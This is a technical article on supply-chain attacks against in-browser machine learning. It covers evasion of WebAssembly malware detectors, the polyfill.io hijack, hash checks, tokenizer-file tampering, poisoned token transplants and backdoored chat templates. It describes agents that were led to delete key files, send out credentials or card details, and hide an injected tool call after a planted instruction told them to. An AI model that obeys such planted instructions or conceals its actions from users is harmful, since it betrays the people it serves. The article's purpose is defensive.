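Some researchers have built detectors that analyse the binary itself. These work well on known malware, but Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Wasm Malware Detection Fail* that small changes to the binary defeat them. They collected 74 malicious binaries, many of them cryptocurrency miners, and wrote 22 kinds of changes that leave a program's behaviour intact. For example, one replaces "add 20" with "subtract −20", and another inserts instructions that have no effect. They applied each change to each binary at ten strengths, in three rounds, and tested six detectors on the resulting 48,840 variants.

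AvastNet, one of two detectors that had scored over 99.8% on unaltered files, missed every sample once the team had inserted enough unnecessary arithmetic and similar instructions. Minos, which turns the binary into a greyscale image, and WasmGuard, whose developers had trained it to withstand altered samples, also missed every sample. MineSweeper counts the instructions typical of mining, so rewriting fewer than a fifth of those was enough to evade it. Altering a binary took a second or two, and most changes hardly slowed the program.

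A poisoned inference runtime would probably be harder to detect than these samples. They averaged about 80 kB. ONNX Runtime's binary is nearly 60 times that size, and an attacker might change only a few of its instructions. Mining also repeats distinctive computations that a detector can learn to recognize. Perrone and Romano found that research on detecting malicious WebAssembly concentrates on mining, so there is little evidence about detecting other kinds of malware.

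Other detectors monitor the program while it runs, so rewritten instructions are less of a problem. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) presents a detector that records how data flows through a running module and looks for the pattern of a miner. *WADE* (2026) describes a more general approach. A neural network learns the order in which a module's functions normally call one another, and the system flags unlikely sequences.

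WADE was designed to detect a different attack, the exploitation of a memory error in a benign module. To catch a poisoned release, its network would have to be trained on an earlier, clean release. Legitimate updates also change the sequence of calls, so they could cause false alarms. An edit inside a single function, such as one that swaps two scores, might not change the sequence.

### Fast detection and reproducible builds

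The companies that monitor npm would reply that they examine new releases as they appear, compare them with earlier versions and often run them in isolation to observe what they do, rather than relying on advisories or any one of these detectors. This has worked well. The malicious DuckDB, `chalk` and `debug` releases were discovered within minutes or hours, so a developer with a cooldown of a few days would have avoided them all. Socket had analysed even the GlassWASM module, with its encrypted text, within about two days of its release.

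But all of these attacks left conspicuous signs for scanners to detect. The September packages contained obfuscated JavaScript, and the GlassWASM module contacted a blockchain and tried to run commands. Suppose instead that an attacker breaks into the machine that compiles ONNX Runtime Web and alters the binary so that any message containing a certain phrase is classified as harmless. The public source code would remain clean, and the package would have its usual files, with no install script or new imports. A scanner that installs the package and monitors its activity would detect nothing, because the altered code runs only when a page runs a model, and changes the result only when the phrase appears.

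Comparing the binary with the previous release would not help much either. Ordinary source changes or a new compiler version can alter a compiled file in thousands of places, and the attacker's edit would be just one of them. Fast scanning is good protection against malware that steals or downloads something, but developers can't count on it to find a subtle change in a compiled file. The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, targeted the build process. Intruders inserted a backdoor into the company's network management software while it was being compiled, and thousands of customers installed the result.

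Reproducible builds address this problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets the same file, byte for byte. Most builds are not reproducible by default, because the compiled file may include the build time or folder names from the machine, or may depend on the order in which the tools processed the source files. The developers have to remove these differences and publish the exact versions of everything they used. Independent people can then repeat the build and compare the hash of their file with that of the released one. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, but somebody needs to investigate it.

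The method works only if somebody repeats the build. A match rules out tampering confined to the publisher's build machine, but it doesn't prove that the source code is harmless. And if everyone uses the same poisoned compiler, they will all get the same poisoned file.

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source repository and build job produced a package. It is easier to check but gives less assurance. It can expose a release that an attacker uploaded from a laptop with a stolen npm token, but not an intruder inside the official build job, because that job would sign the altered file as usual.

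A developer who doesn't want to rely on Microsoft's build machines can compile ONNX Runtime Web from source and serve the result from the site's own server. They have to repeat the work for every update and still trust the compiler.

Model weights are harder to verify because retraining is expensive, may require unpublished data and rarely produces identical weights. But many models for the browser, including the default sentiment classifier in Transformers.js, are conversions of a model that somebody else trained. A developer can repeat the conversion from the original weights and use the resulting file instead of the downloaded one.

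## Runtime files served by a CDN: polyfill.io and the browser's hash checks

With the default settings of Transformers.js, the visitor's browser downloads the inference runtime from a jsDelivr server. Even if the publisher's build is sound, whoever controls that server can answer each request with any file. In June 2024, security researchers found that the new owner of another script-hosting domain, polyfill.io, was sending malicious JavaScript to visitors of sites that had linked to the domain for years.

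### The sale of polyfill.io

A polyfill is JavaScript code that supplies a feature an older browser lacks. Andrew Betts built polyfill.io at the Financial Times in 2014, according to cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026). A developer added one script tag to a page, and the service identified each visitor's browser and sent only the polyfills that browser needed.

In February 2024 Funnull, a CDN company little known in the industry, bought the domain and the project's GitHub account. Betts told site owners to remove the link at once. He argued that no website still needed the polyfills, and that loading a script implies "an incredible relationship of trust with that third party" (Socket, *Namecheap Takes Down Polyfill.io Service Following Supply Chain Attack*). Cloudflare, which runs a large CDN, set up a clean mirror, but hundreds of thousands of sites kept the old link.

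The malicious code first appears in Cloudflare's records of its customers' pages on 8 June. Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) made the attack public on 25 June. The code that Sansec decoded sent people on phones to a sports betting site through a domain spelled to look like Google Analytics. It tried to redirect every phone user who had arrived from another site, and a random 10 to 20% of other phone users, depending on the hour. It ignored desktop computers and logged-in administrators, so a site owner who checked the page on a desktop would have seen nothing wrong.

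Cloudflare began rewriting polyfill.io links to point to its own mirror, and did so automatically for sites on its free plan. It skipped pages with a Content Security Policy, because the policy might have blocked the new address. On 27 June the registrar Namecheap suspended the domain.

Most news reports put the number of affected sites at 100,000. The script-monitoring vendor cside traces this figure to a search tool that stops at 100,000 results by default, and found more than 490,000 sites when it searched past the limit. A better documented count comes from Censys, which scans the internet for publicly reachable servers. Its *July 2* (2024) reports 384,773 hosts whose pages still linked to polyfill.io on 2 July. All these figures count sites that linked to the service, and they don't show how many visitors received the malicious script.

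In May 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Funnull, mainly for supplying infrastructure to investment scams. The US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* also mentions code for web developers that Funnull had bought and altered. The security company Hudson Rock later linked North Korean hackers to the Polyfill attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Supply Chain Attack Impacting 100k Sites Linked to North Korea*.

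On 18 May 2026, after the suspension, cside found 61,593 pages that still linked to polyfill.io. A few days later the domain moved to another registrar, and its server began responding to requests with a prompt for a username and password, according to Trend Micro's *「polyfill.io問題」再燃に学ぶサプライチェーンセキュリティ* (2026). Visitors to the linking sites saw a login box. Toshiba and Muji advised anyone who had filled it in to change their password, according to SC Media's *Toshiba and Muji warn of fake login screens from polyfill.io*. Nobody has established who owns the domain now.

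The owner of one of the sites had followed the documentation of MathJax, a library for displaying formulas, in 2022. janert.me's *The polyfill.io Sign-In Phishing Incident* (2026) reports that the recommended way to include MathJax had used a link to polyfill.io.

### Hash checks on a script that varies

Subresource Integrity (SRI), the browser's hash check for scripts, existed long before the attack. It would have blocked the malicious script, along with most of the genuine ones, because polyfill.io sent different files to different browsers from the same address, and any update to a polyfill changed those files.

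SRI accepts a list of hashes for one file, but for polyfill.io the list would have needed a hash for every combination of polyfills the service might send. A visitor whose combination was missing would have received no polyfills, and visitors with unusual or outdated browsers were the most likely to need them.

Many scripts on the web have this problem. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites a study that visited tens of thousands of domains daily and found that only 3% of script addresses served static content.

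An attack on the web-testing service Optimizely in November 2026 exploited another script of this kind. Each customer's pages load a script from Optimizely's CDN, and its contents depend on the experiments the customer is running. *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely* (Helme, 2026) reports that on 16 November malicious code appeared in the scripts of 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom. The code stole payment card details and swapped cryptocurrency addresses. The attacker had somehow gained permission to edit the customers' projects, and the CDN, which was working normally, delivered the edited scripts under Optimizely's certificate.

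### Runtime files on jsDelivr and unpkg

Runtime files suit hash checks much better. A WASM binary in a released version of `onnxruntime-web` is the same for every browser and never changes, so one hash is enough. The same is true of a tokenizer file at a fixed commit.

Hash checks don't work reliably with a tag that moves to each new build. The sample code in ONNX Runtime's deployment guide uses such a tag, `@dev`, although the sentence above it is about release versions. If a developer added a hash to that address, it would match only until Microsoft published the next build. The browser would then block the binary and the model would stop working. Without a hash, anyone who managed to publish a development build on npm could reach the site's visitors without the site's owner installing or building anything. Sample code can also stay in use for a long time, as MathJax's link to polyfill.io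 did.

ONNX Runtime Web's default is safer than the setup in its sample. It looks for its WebAssembly binary beside the site's own JavaScript unless the developer or a library such as Transformers.js sets another address.

When the address includes an exact version number, the remaining danger is that an intruder, a dishonest employee or a new owner of the CDN could alter the file. polyfill.io had served sites for nearly ten years before it was sold. A CDN domain can also change hands without a sale. In July 2025 somebody registered the expired domain of a CDN that had closed years earlier, while thousands of websites, code repositories and documentation pages still linked to it. The Hacker News reported this case in *An Abandoned CDN Domain Was Re-Registered. Thousands of Sites Still Call It* (2026), an article that promotes a monitoring service and doesn't name the domain.

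HTTPS does not protect users in any of these situations. It verifies that the browser is connected to the right server, but that server can still send the wrong file.

### Subresource Integrity in script tags and fetch()

To use SRI on a script, the developer puts the expected hash in the tag's `integrity` attribute. The browser downloads the file, computes its hash and compares the two before running the script. If they differ, it treats the download as failed and fires an error event, which the page can use to load a copy from somewhere else.

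When the script is on another site's server, the check also requires CORS, which lets a server permit pages from other sites to read its files. Browsers don't show a login box for a script requested this way, so correct use of SRI would also have prevented the polyfill.io login prompts that visitors saw in 2026. According to HTTP Archive's *Security*, 25.9% of web pages on desktop and 23.6% on mobile use SRI.

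A page's JavaScript requests WASM binaries and model files with `fetch()`, not through script tags. The Fetch Standard, which defines how browsers make requests, gives `fetch()` an `integrity` option that takes the same kind of hash as a script tag, so SRI works there too. In *I built what browsers refused to ship*, Ezzaydia wrongly writes that files requested with `fetch()` get "zero integrity protection".

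Hash checks can also apply to files loaded with `fetch()`, because W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), the draft standard for the feature, treats the hash as part of the request. The draft adds the `integrity` attribute only to the HTML elements `script` and `link`, and MDN's *Subresource Integrity*, a reference page for web developers, describes the same two elements. This may be why some people think the checks work only there.

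The option does nothing unless the code making the request sets it, and ONNX Runtime Web doesn't set it when downloading its loader script. A site can send the `Integrity-Policy` header to make the browser block scripts that have no hash. The header covers only scripts and stylesheets, so binaries and model files requested with `fetch()` still load unchecked.

### Module imports and workers

The loader script is a JavaScript module, and an `import` statement has no place for a hash. The developer can put the hash in an import map, a block of JSON in the page that lists where to find modules. The map's `integrity` section pairs a module's address with the expected hash, and the browser then checks the module even if another module imports it. Chrome and Safari added this section in 2024 and Firefox in 2025. Older browsers ignore it and load the module without checking it.

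A page's import map has no effect inside the background workers that ONNX Runtime Web uses for multi-threading. The command that starts a worker also has no `integrity` option.

When a multi-threaded page loads the runtime's loader from a CDN, the import map can't be used to check the loader even outside the workers, because the runtime imports it from a temporary blob address. The browser generates a new address each time, so the developer can't list it in the map. The `Integrity-Policy` header doesn't help, because W3C's draft exempts local addresses, including blobs. A site could therefore require a hash for every script and still run an unchecked loader from jsDelivr.

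The developer can avoid this by downloading the loader before the runtime does. The page requests it with `fetch()` and a hash, turns the result into a blob and passes the blob's URL to the runtime through `wasmPaths`. A blob's contents can't change once it is created, so workers started from that URL run the code that passed the check.

### Loading a WASM binary and a tokenizer file with known hashes

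Suppose a page uses ONNX Runtime Web with a binary from jsDelivr and a `tokenizer.json` from Hugging Face. The developer first fixes both addresses, the binary's to an exact version and the tokenizer file's to a commit. The binary's hash can come from the copy in the project folder, which npm has already checked against the lockfile. For the tokenizer file, the developer downloads a copy, examines it and computes the hash. The page then contains these lines, with the hashes shortened here to dots:

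```js
const binary = await fetch(wasmUrl, { integrity: 'sha256-…' });
ort.env.wasm.wasmBinary = await binary.arrayBuffer();

const file = await fetch(tokenizerUrl, { integrity: 'sha256-…' });
const tokenizer = await file.json();
```

If one byte of the binary differs, the browser still downloads the whole file and decompresses it if it was compressed for transfer. It then computes the SHA-256 hash, which doesn't match the expected one, so `fetch()` fails with a `TypeError`, as it would if the network connection had broken. The second line never runs, so the runtime never receives the altered binary.

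The tokenizer file fails the hash check in the same way, even if the only difference is a harmless extra space. Whoever altered the file can still stop the model from working, but can't make the page use their version. The code has to handle the error, for example by requesting a copy from the site's own server with the same hash. Repeating the request without a hash would remove this protection.

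Many tools print SHA-256 hashes in hexadecimal, but SRI expects base64. A hexadecimal value never matches, so the developer notices the mistake immediately. A misspelled method name is more dangerous. If the developer writes `sha-256-` instead of `sha256-`, the browser doesn't recognise the method and, under W3C's rules, accepts the file as if the page had stated no hash. The developer can test for this by changing one character in the hash itself and confirming that the file no longer loads.

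In Transformers.js, the library requests the model files itself. The `env.fetch` setting lets the page replace the download function, and the replacement can be short:

```js
env.fetch = (url, options) => {
  const integrity = hashes[String(url)];
  if (!integrity) throw new Error('No known hash: ' + url);
  return fetch(url, { ...options, integrity });
};
```

Here `hashes` is a table in the site's own code that maps each file's address to its expected hash. Without the third line, a file missing from the table would load unchecked. Requests for only part of a file would need separate handling, since a part can't match the hash of the whole.

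### Files of several gigabytes

The `integrity` option works well for a tokenizer file or a 5 MB binary but is awkward for a large language model. The browser must receive and check the whole file before releasing any of it, so the page can't process the weights as they arrive. The browser's built-in alternative, `crypto.subtle.digest`, also needs the complete input. Ezzaydia reports a jump in memory use at 1 GB and a browser crash at 4 GB.

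Hashing time is a smaller problem. A 4 GB file usually takes seconds to hash, but more than five minutes to download at 100 megabits a second.

Ezzaydia wrote VerifyFetch, an open-source package, to reduce the memory use. It computes the hash piece by piece as the data arrives and, by his figures, needs about 2 MB of memory regardless of file size. It can also store a separate hash for each piece. In the sample configuration for its WebLLM edition, a 512 MB file of weights has one hash per megabyte. The page can then reject a bad file at the first altered piece and resume an interrupted download. For a 4 GB model, the list of about 4,000 hashes would take roughly 200 kB.

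WebLLM users had asked for integrity checks for model loading in issue 761 of the project's GitHub repository, according to Pkg Stats' *@verifyfetch/webllm*, which reproduces the package's manual. VerifyFetch's author offers the WebLLM edition as a way to get these checks without waiting for changes to WebLLM. It downloads and checks the model's files, then places them in the browser caches that WebLLM searches, so WebLLM doesn't download them again.

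The sample configuration takes the files from the `main` branch, so a legitimate update by the model's owner would make the check fail. A developer can avoid this by using a commit instead. VerifyFetch is also one more npm package to trust, and its hashing code is a WASM binary. A hijacked version of the package could approve any file.

Many models can be checked without a special tool. WebLLM's weights come in several files, and ONNX models can also keep their weights outside the main file. If each file is a few hundred megabytes or less, `fetch()` can check them one at a time without holding the whole model in memory.

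### Copies on the site's own server

The loader script and the WASM binary are worth self-hosting because together they are only a few megabytes, and the tokenizer and configuration files are usually small enough too. Weights cost more to serve, so a site with many visitors might leave them on Hugging Face and check their hashes.

Self-hosting a file protects a site only if the copy doesn't update automatically. Some Optimizely customers served their script from their own domains, and the attack reached them too, because the contents still came from the same Optimizely project. Similarly, a site whose server refreshes its copy from jsDelivr every night would look self-hosted but would still receive a poisoned file within a day.

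Hash checks offer less protection for files hosted on the site's own server, because an intruder who can alter the binary there can usually also alter the page that contains its hash.

### Poisoned files in the browser's cache

In December 2023, an attacker used a former employee's npm account to publish malicious versions of Connect Kit, a JavaScript library from the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger. These versions emptied users' wallets. Ledger published a fix, but CDN delivery and caching prolonged the exposure, according to cside.

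Whether a cached file gets a hash check depends on which cache holds it. Files from the browser's automatic cache go through the same `integrity` check as new downloads. Transformers.js uses a separate store, the Cache API, which the page's own code reads and writes. The library looks there before it calls the download function, so a file already in the store skips the check in `env.fetch`. If a site added hashes after an attack, new visitors would be protected, but returning visitors would still load the poisoned file from the store. ONNX Runtime's guide suggests keeping large models in IndexedDB, the browser's built-in database, where they would skip the check in the same way.

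A malicious script could exploit this. Any script on the page can write to the site's browser storage, so a hijacked package that was live for two hours could save an altered `tokenizer.json` there. Even after the developer removed the package and rebuilt the site, the file would remain in the browsers of everyone who had visited during those two hours. The DuckDB malware did not do this, but it would take only a few lines of code.

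After an attack, the developer can change the `cacheKey` setting, which names the library's cache and is `transformers-cache` by default. The library then starts with an empty cache and downloads everything again. The page should also delete the old cache to free space and ensure that nothing else uses it.

A more lasting solution is to check files each time the page reads them. Hugging Face's settings let a developer supply a custom cache with the functions `match`, which finds a file, and `put`, which saves one. The `match` function can hash the stored file and report it as missing if the hash is wrong, which makes the library download a new copy. Hashing a tokenizer file is quick, but hashing several gigabytes of weights would delay every visit, so the developer might check the weights only once per release.

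### Checks for a whole application

With all these measures, developers have to add a hash to each request, and an attacker can exploit a single file they forget. Browser makers are working on checks that cover entire applications. *Intent to prototype and ship* (Kilic, 2025) describes the `Integrity-Policy` header as Mozilla's first milestone towards full web application integrity. Chrome was already shipping the header at the time.

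Engineers from Mozilla, Cloudflare and other organisations have also been drafting a scheme called Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT). A site would publish a manifest with the hashes of its files, and the browser would enforce it. A public log would record the manifests, so that a site couldn't secretly send one visitor a different version. On a page that runs a model, the scheme would protect files requested with `fetch()` only if the manifest also covered them.

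LiMS, a prototype by So and colleagues, works in existing browsers and can handle scripts that change. It installs a service worker, a script that intercepts all of a page's requests. The worker checks each file with the site's server, which applies rules that the site's owner sets, and blocks the request if the file breaks them. A rule can require an exact hash, or it can allow the contents to change as long as, for instance, the file still comes from the same network. In simulated tests on 450 sites, LiMS added a few hundred milliseconds to the first page load and almost nothing to later ones.

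However, LiMS checks a copy that the site's server downloads, and the visitor's browser then requests a separate copy. The polyfill.io malware activated only on phones and avoided administrators. A CDN that chose its targets this way could send a clean file to the server and a poisoned one to the visitor. A hash check in the visitor's browser doesn't have this weakness for files that never change, such as a released WASM binary.

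## Tokenizer files: rewriting a model's output by editing one string

A tokenizer file is easy to protect with a hash, but it is one of the easiest model files to tamper with. To change a model's answers through its weights, an attacker must work out which of many millions of numbers to alter. `tokenizer.json` is plain text, so a few seconds in a text editor can be enough to change the answers.

### A vocabulary of six tokens

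The main part of the file is the vocabulary, which pairs each token with an ID. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries, but six are enough to show the attack if we ignore the spaces between words.

| ID | Original string | Altered string |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The | The |
| 1 | door | door |
| 2 | is | is |
| 3 | locked | **unlocked** |
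| 4 | open | open |
| 5 | . | . |

Suppose a visitor types "The door is" and the model must finish the sentence. Encoding turns the words into the IDs 0, 1 and 2. The model gives each of the six IDs a score for how well it would fit next, and picks 3. It then repeats the calculation with 3 added to the end of the input, and picks 5. Decoding looks up both IDs in the vocabulary, and the visitor reads "The door is locked."

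The altered file still turns the visitor's words into 0, 1 and 2. The weights are the same, so the model computes the same scores and again picks 3 and 5. But the visitor reads "The door is unlocked." The new string can be any length, so a single ID can turn into a whole sentence or a web address.

The edit also affects encoding, because both directions use the same vocabulary. The altered file has no entry for "locked", so if the visitor types that word, a real tokenizer would usually split it into shorter pieces, such as "lock" and "ed". The model can often process these just as well, so the visitor would probably notice nothing.

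### HiddenLayer's demonstrations on Phi-4

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer used this method against an agent, a model that can call tools such as a command line. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) reports three changes to the vocabulary of Microsoft's language model Phi-4, each of which replaced one string.

One edit redirected web addresses. In Phi-4's vocabulary, ID 1684 stands for `://`, which follows "https" in an address. The edit replaced this string with one that included another server's address, so the original address became a parameter of the new one. When the agent opened the link, the other server logged the request and passed it on to the real site, so the agent still got the page it requested.

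In another edit, Divyanshu changed the string for ID 3973 from `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, to a command that deletes a file of passwords and keys. When a user asked the agent to list the files, it deleted that file instead. The attack was not well hidden, because the agent's report included the command that had run.

The third edit added a tool call. Phi-4 writes its tool calls as a list that ends with a square bracket, token ID 60. The new string for this ID contained a complete extra call followed by the bracket, so every list ended with a call the model had not generated. In the full demonstration, the extra call sent the machine's stored keys to an outside server. The server's reply included an instruction never to mention the extra call, and the model followed it.

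Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, explains that punctuation is a good target because an attacker can count on it appearing. A model may never write a particular word, but every web address contains `://` and every list of tool calls needs closing punctuation. The altered output also remains valid, so the program that reads it reports no error.

The method's weakness is that the edit has no trigger. ID 60 decodes to the longer string wherever the model generates it, including in footnotes and code, so anyone who reads enough output will eventually see the stray text. Replacing a rarer token would be harder to spot but would change the output less often.

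### Formats and fine-tuning

HiddenLayer says the attack works on SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF models. SafeTensors, a common format for weights, and ONNX both rely on a separate `tokenizer.json`. GGUF packs the weights, vocabulary and settings into one file, so the attacker edits the vocabulary inside it. GGUF models, like ONNX models, can run in a web page. *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (2026) describes wllama, which runs them there using a WebAssembly build of the inference runtime llama.cpp.

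Divyanshu also states that an altered vocabulary survives fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a new task. This is plausible because fine-tuning changes the weights and normally doesn't change the vocabulary, but he doesn't describe a test. Fine-tuning might still weaken the attack. When the new training text contains the word missing from the vocabulary, the altered tokenizer splits it into pieces, and the model may learn to write those pieces instead of the altered token.

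A tampered tokenizer file can spread to other models through copying. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* notes that hundreds of derived models may share one tokenizer. Someone who converts a model to ONNX for the browser usually copies its tokenizer file too, and can tamper with the copy even if the original is sound.

An attacker can also use a malformed tokenizer file to attack the software that reads it. OSV's *CVE-2026-85670* (2026) describes a memory error in Hugging Face's Rust tokenizer library that a crafted `tokenizer.json` can trigger when it loads. The browser library is separate code, written in JavaScript.

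### Changing what the model reads

NVIDIA's account is older than HiddenLayer's and concentrates on attacks on encoding, in which the model receives something other than what the user typed. Its example uses BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The tokenizer turns "deny all unauthorized users" into six IDs: 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198 and 102. The first and last mark the start and end of the text, and 9772 stands for "deny".

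The attacker changes the entry for "deny" to 3499, the ID of "allow". The user still sees "deny", but the model processes an order to allow all unauthorized users. NVIDIA found that AutoTokenizer, the usual Python tool for loading tokenizers, did not check that every string had its own ID.

This version leaves traces because two strings now share ID 3499, so decoding it could produce either word, and 9772 has no string. An attacker could avoid both problems by swapping the two IDs. The model would then process "deny" as "allow" and vice versa, but if it repeated the user's sentence, the decoder would reverse the swap and the user would see what they had typed.

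In NVIDIA's scenario, the attacker can write either to the model's repository or to the folder where a program keeps its downloaded copy. For a web page, the equivalent of that folder is the browser's storage.

### Sabotage through tokenizer transplants

Developers sometimes combine parts of several models instead of training a new one. If the models have different vocabularies, a tool can transplant tokens from a donor model into a base model. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a donor can carry a token that does nothing until somebody transplants it.

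A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The base has no vector for a token that only the donor knows, so the tool has to construct one. It finds a weighted sum of tokens that both models share which comes close to the new token's vector in the donor. It then applies the same coefficients to the base's vectors for those shared tokens:

```text
donor:  x ≈ β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₖdₖ
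base:   y = β₁b₁ + β₂b₂ + … + βₖbₖ
```

Here `x` is the new token's vector in the donor, and `y` is the vector the tool builds for that token in the base. The vectors `d` and `b` represent the shared tokens in the donor and the base. Because the two models arrange their vectors differently, one set of coefficients can give a harmless `x` and a harmful `y`. The attacker looks for coefficients that put `y` close to the base model's average internal state, which makes the base likely to output the token in almost any context. The coefficients must also keep `x` away from the directions in which the donor's states vary most, so that the donor hardly ever outputs the token.

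The team measured the share of replies that contained the token. In 10 of 20 pairings of small models, the token appeared in at least half the replies on at least one of three prompt sets, while the donor produced it in no more than 5% of replies on any set. Larger models brought the total to 65 pairings. One donor, Gemma-2-2B, could be used to attack 13 base models, although each needed its own poisoned token. On 8 of the 13, the token appeared in more than 99% of replies on average.

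The attacker chooses the token's text, which might be gibberish that makes the model useless, an insult in the middle of a maths solution, or a code that secretly marks the output. Merging the finished model with a clean one did not remove the token. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, a summary for general readers by the attack's creators, says the attack also survives LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, but the paper's results are more mixed. LoRA suppressed the token on prompts similar to the new training data, but the token still appeared in more than 87% of outputs when the model had to continue text from Wikipedia.

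For this attack, the attacker has to add the new token's vector to the donor's weights as well as edit `tokenizer.json`. This happens before a model reaches the web. Visitors to a page don't run transplant tools, but they could receive a model built with one. A hash check would pass, because the fault was already in the model when the developer computed the hash. Generating a few hundred replies and counting unusual tokens would expose most versions of the attack, since a token that appears in nearly every reply is easy to notice.

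### Chat templates

A chat model takes a conversation in a fixed layout, with markers that show which parts come from the user, the model and the site's operator. A small program called a chat template comes with the model and produces this layout every time somebody sends a message. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, so a template can treat some messages differently from others.

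An attacker who edits a chat template can add a condition that triggers hidden instructions, which an altered vocabulary can't do. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to existing templates. If the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, the new lines inserted an instruction ahead of the operator's own, in the position the model has learned to treat as most authoritative. For any other message, the template's output was identical to the original's.

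The team tested 18 models on factual questions. When a question included the phrase "please answer precisely", the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible wrong answers. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 15% on average, but hardly changed when the phrase was absent. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model changed its answer from a priest to a doctor. Other templates made the models add an attacker's web address to their replies. This worked about 90% of the time when the address was in plain view and 81% when it was in a hidden comment.

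The models were following instructions, as their makers had trained them to do. Fogel and colleagues found that models that followed instructions more faithfully were easier to exploit this way. Filters that examine the user's message don't help, because the template adds its text separately.

Hugging Face's security scans did not flag a poisoned GGUF file that the team uploaded. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, and the file's template contained only ordinary conditions and text. Some older templates contained malicious code, which ran on the user's computer if the program loading the model did not isolate it. JFrog reports that the Python package llama-cpp-python fixed this in version 0.2.72, but the fix does not stop hidden instructions.

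The experiments used GGUF files, but a template can also be stored in `tokenizer_config.json`, which Transformers.js downloads. Promptfoo's *Covert Template System Backdoor* describes the same attack using that file.

### What surveys of GGUF templates found

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, an early account of poisoned templates, appeared in July 2025 and led the data analysis company Splunk to look for real cases. Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models in January 2026. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson describes downloading only about the first 20 MB of each file, enough to read the template without the weights. He collected data from about 156,000 files and, after removing duplicates, had roughly 50 distinct templates to inspect.

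Hodgkinson found nothing malicious. Some files contained a different template from the one on the model's public page, which could be a sign of tampering, but the differences were stylistic or adapted the template to other software. He concluded that template poisoning was "a plausible but currently unexploited risk".

The figure of 50 is surprisingly low. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face in April 2026, and three months of growth can hardly explain the gap. Hodgkinson probably grouped templates that the other team counted separately. If so, the grouping could have hidden templates that differed from others by only a few added lines.

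A wider search also found no real attacks. The developer of *c4nary*, an open-source scanner, ran it on 137,698 templates and flagged 28 repositories. In 24, the template tried to run code, and in the other 4 it contained hidden instructions with a trigger. All 28 appeared to be tests or research. According to a Hugging Face document that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, an earlier scan of more than 116,000 GGUF models for templates that run code had found one dangerous model, a researcher's demonstration.

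These results are good evidence that crude attacks are rare, but weaker evidence about careful ones. According to c4nary's own documentation, an attacker can rephrase a hidden instruction to avoid the scanner's word lists. The surveys also covered mostly GGUF files, whereas most models for Transformers.js come with a separate `tokenizer_config.json`.

### A classifier, a translator and an agent in a web page

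None of these teams describes an attack on a model running inside a web page. HiddenLayer's agent had a command line, which a page can't provide. Fogel and colleagues attacked a shopping agent that controlled a browser from outside and whose model ran in a separate server program. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker at checkout and then completed the purchase as usual.

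The tokenizer attacks should still work in a web page, because the browser's tokenizer library reads the same kind of `tokenizer.json`. Hugging Face's example for that library downloads the file without a hash from the `main` branch, which can change. The harm an altered file can do depends on how the page uses the model's output.

A classifier takes its label names from `config.json` and doesn't decode output tokens, so changing the text of an output token has no effect. Divyanshu lists classification labels among the possible targets, but that applies only when a text generator writes the label as a word. The danger for a classifier is an encoding attack. If an abuse filter's tokenizer gives a threatening word the ID of a friendly one, the filter will let the threat through with a normal-looking score.

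A translator is vulnerable in both directions, and its users would struggle to notice tampering, because somebody who translates a message into Greek usually can't check the Greek. A changed number or a missing "not" could alter the terms of a sale or the dose of a medicine. But the attacker can't choose which message to alter, because the same substitution applies to everyone's text.

If a web page inserts a model's output as HTML without cleaning it first, an attacker could do much more than alter text. A token's new string could include markup that runs JavaScript, which would give the attacker the same access to the page as a poisoned loader script would. Chat pages are especially at risk because they often convert the model's replies to HTML to show headings and links. Developers can prevent this by inserting the output as plain text or by passing it through a sanitizer, a library that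 removes anything executable.

An attack on an agent doesn't require such a mistake, because the page is supposed to act on the model's output. Even without a command line, the agent may be able to send a message, place an order or read an account on a site where the visitor has logged in. A tool call added through the tokenizer file would have the same permissions. The page's code should therefore limit which calls it accepts and ask the visitor before sending data or spending money. The confirmation request should show the actual call, since the model's summary may leave it out, as in HiddenLayer's demonstration.

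### Checking a tokenizer file

Hash checks in the browser should cover `tokenizer_config.json` and any separate template file as well as `tokenizer.json`. To check whether a file was sound when its hash was recorded, the developer needs something else to compare it with.

The best reference for checking a converted model's tokenizer file is the original publisher's version. The two files may differ in spacing or in the order of their entries, so a short script should load both and compare the string for each ID. It should also compare the other sections, because `tokenizer.json` can contain rules that rewrite text before encoding or after decoding, and an attacker could use these without changing the vocabulary. Any difference needs an explanation, such as tokens that the converter added for a new task.

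Developers can compare chat templates in the same way, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool for doing so. They warn that the comparison will produce false alarms because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. Templates are short enough for reviewers to read and check for a condition that tests the user's words. According to OWASP (2026), two members of the team presented a template scanner at a conference in November 2026, along with a proposal to let SBOMs list templates as components that publishers can sign.

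Holmes recommends digitally signing entire models. A publisher signs a list of the files' hashes, and the developer verifies the signature before using the model. A valid signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. If a stranger converted the model and signed the result, the signature shows only that the files haven't changed since the stranger signed them.

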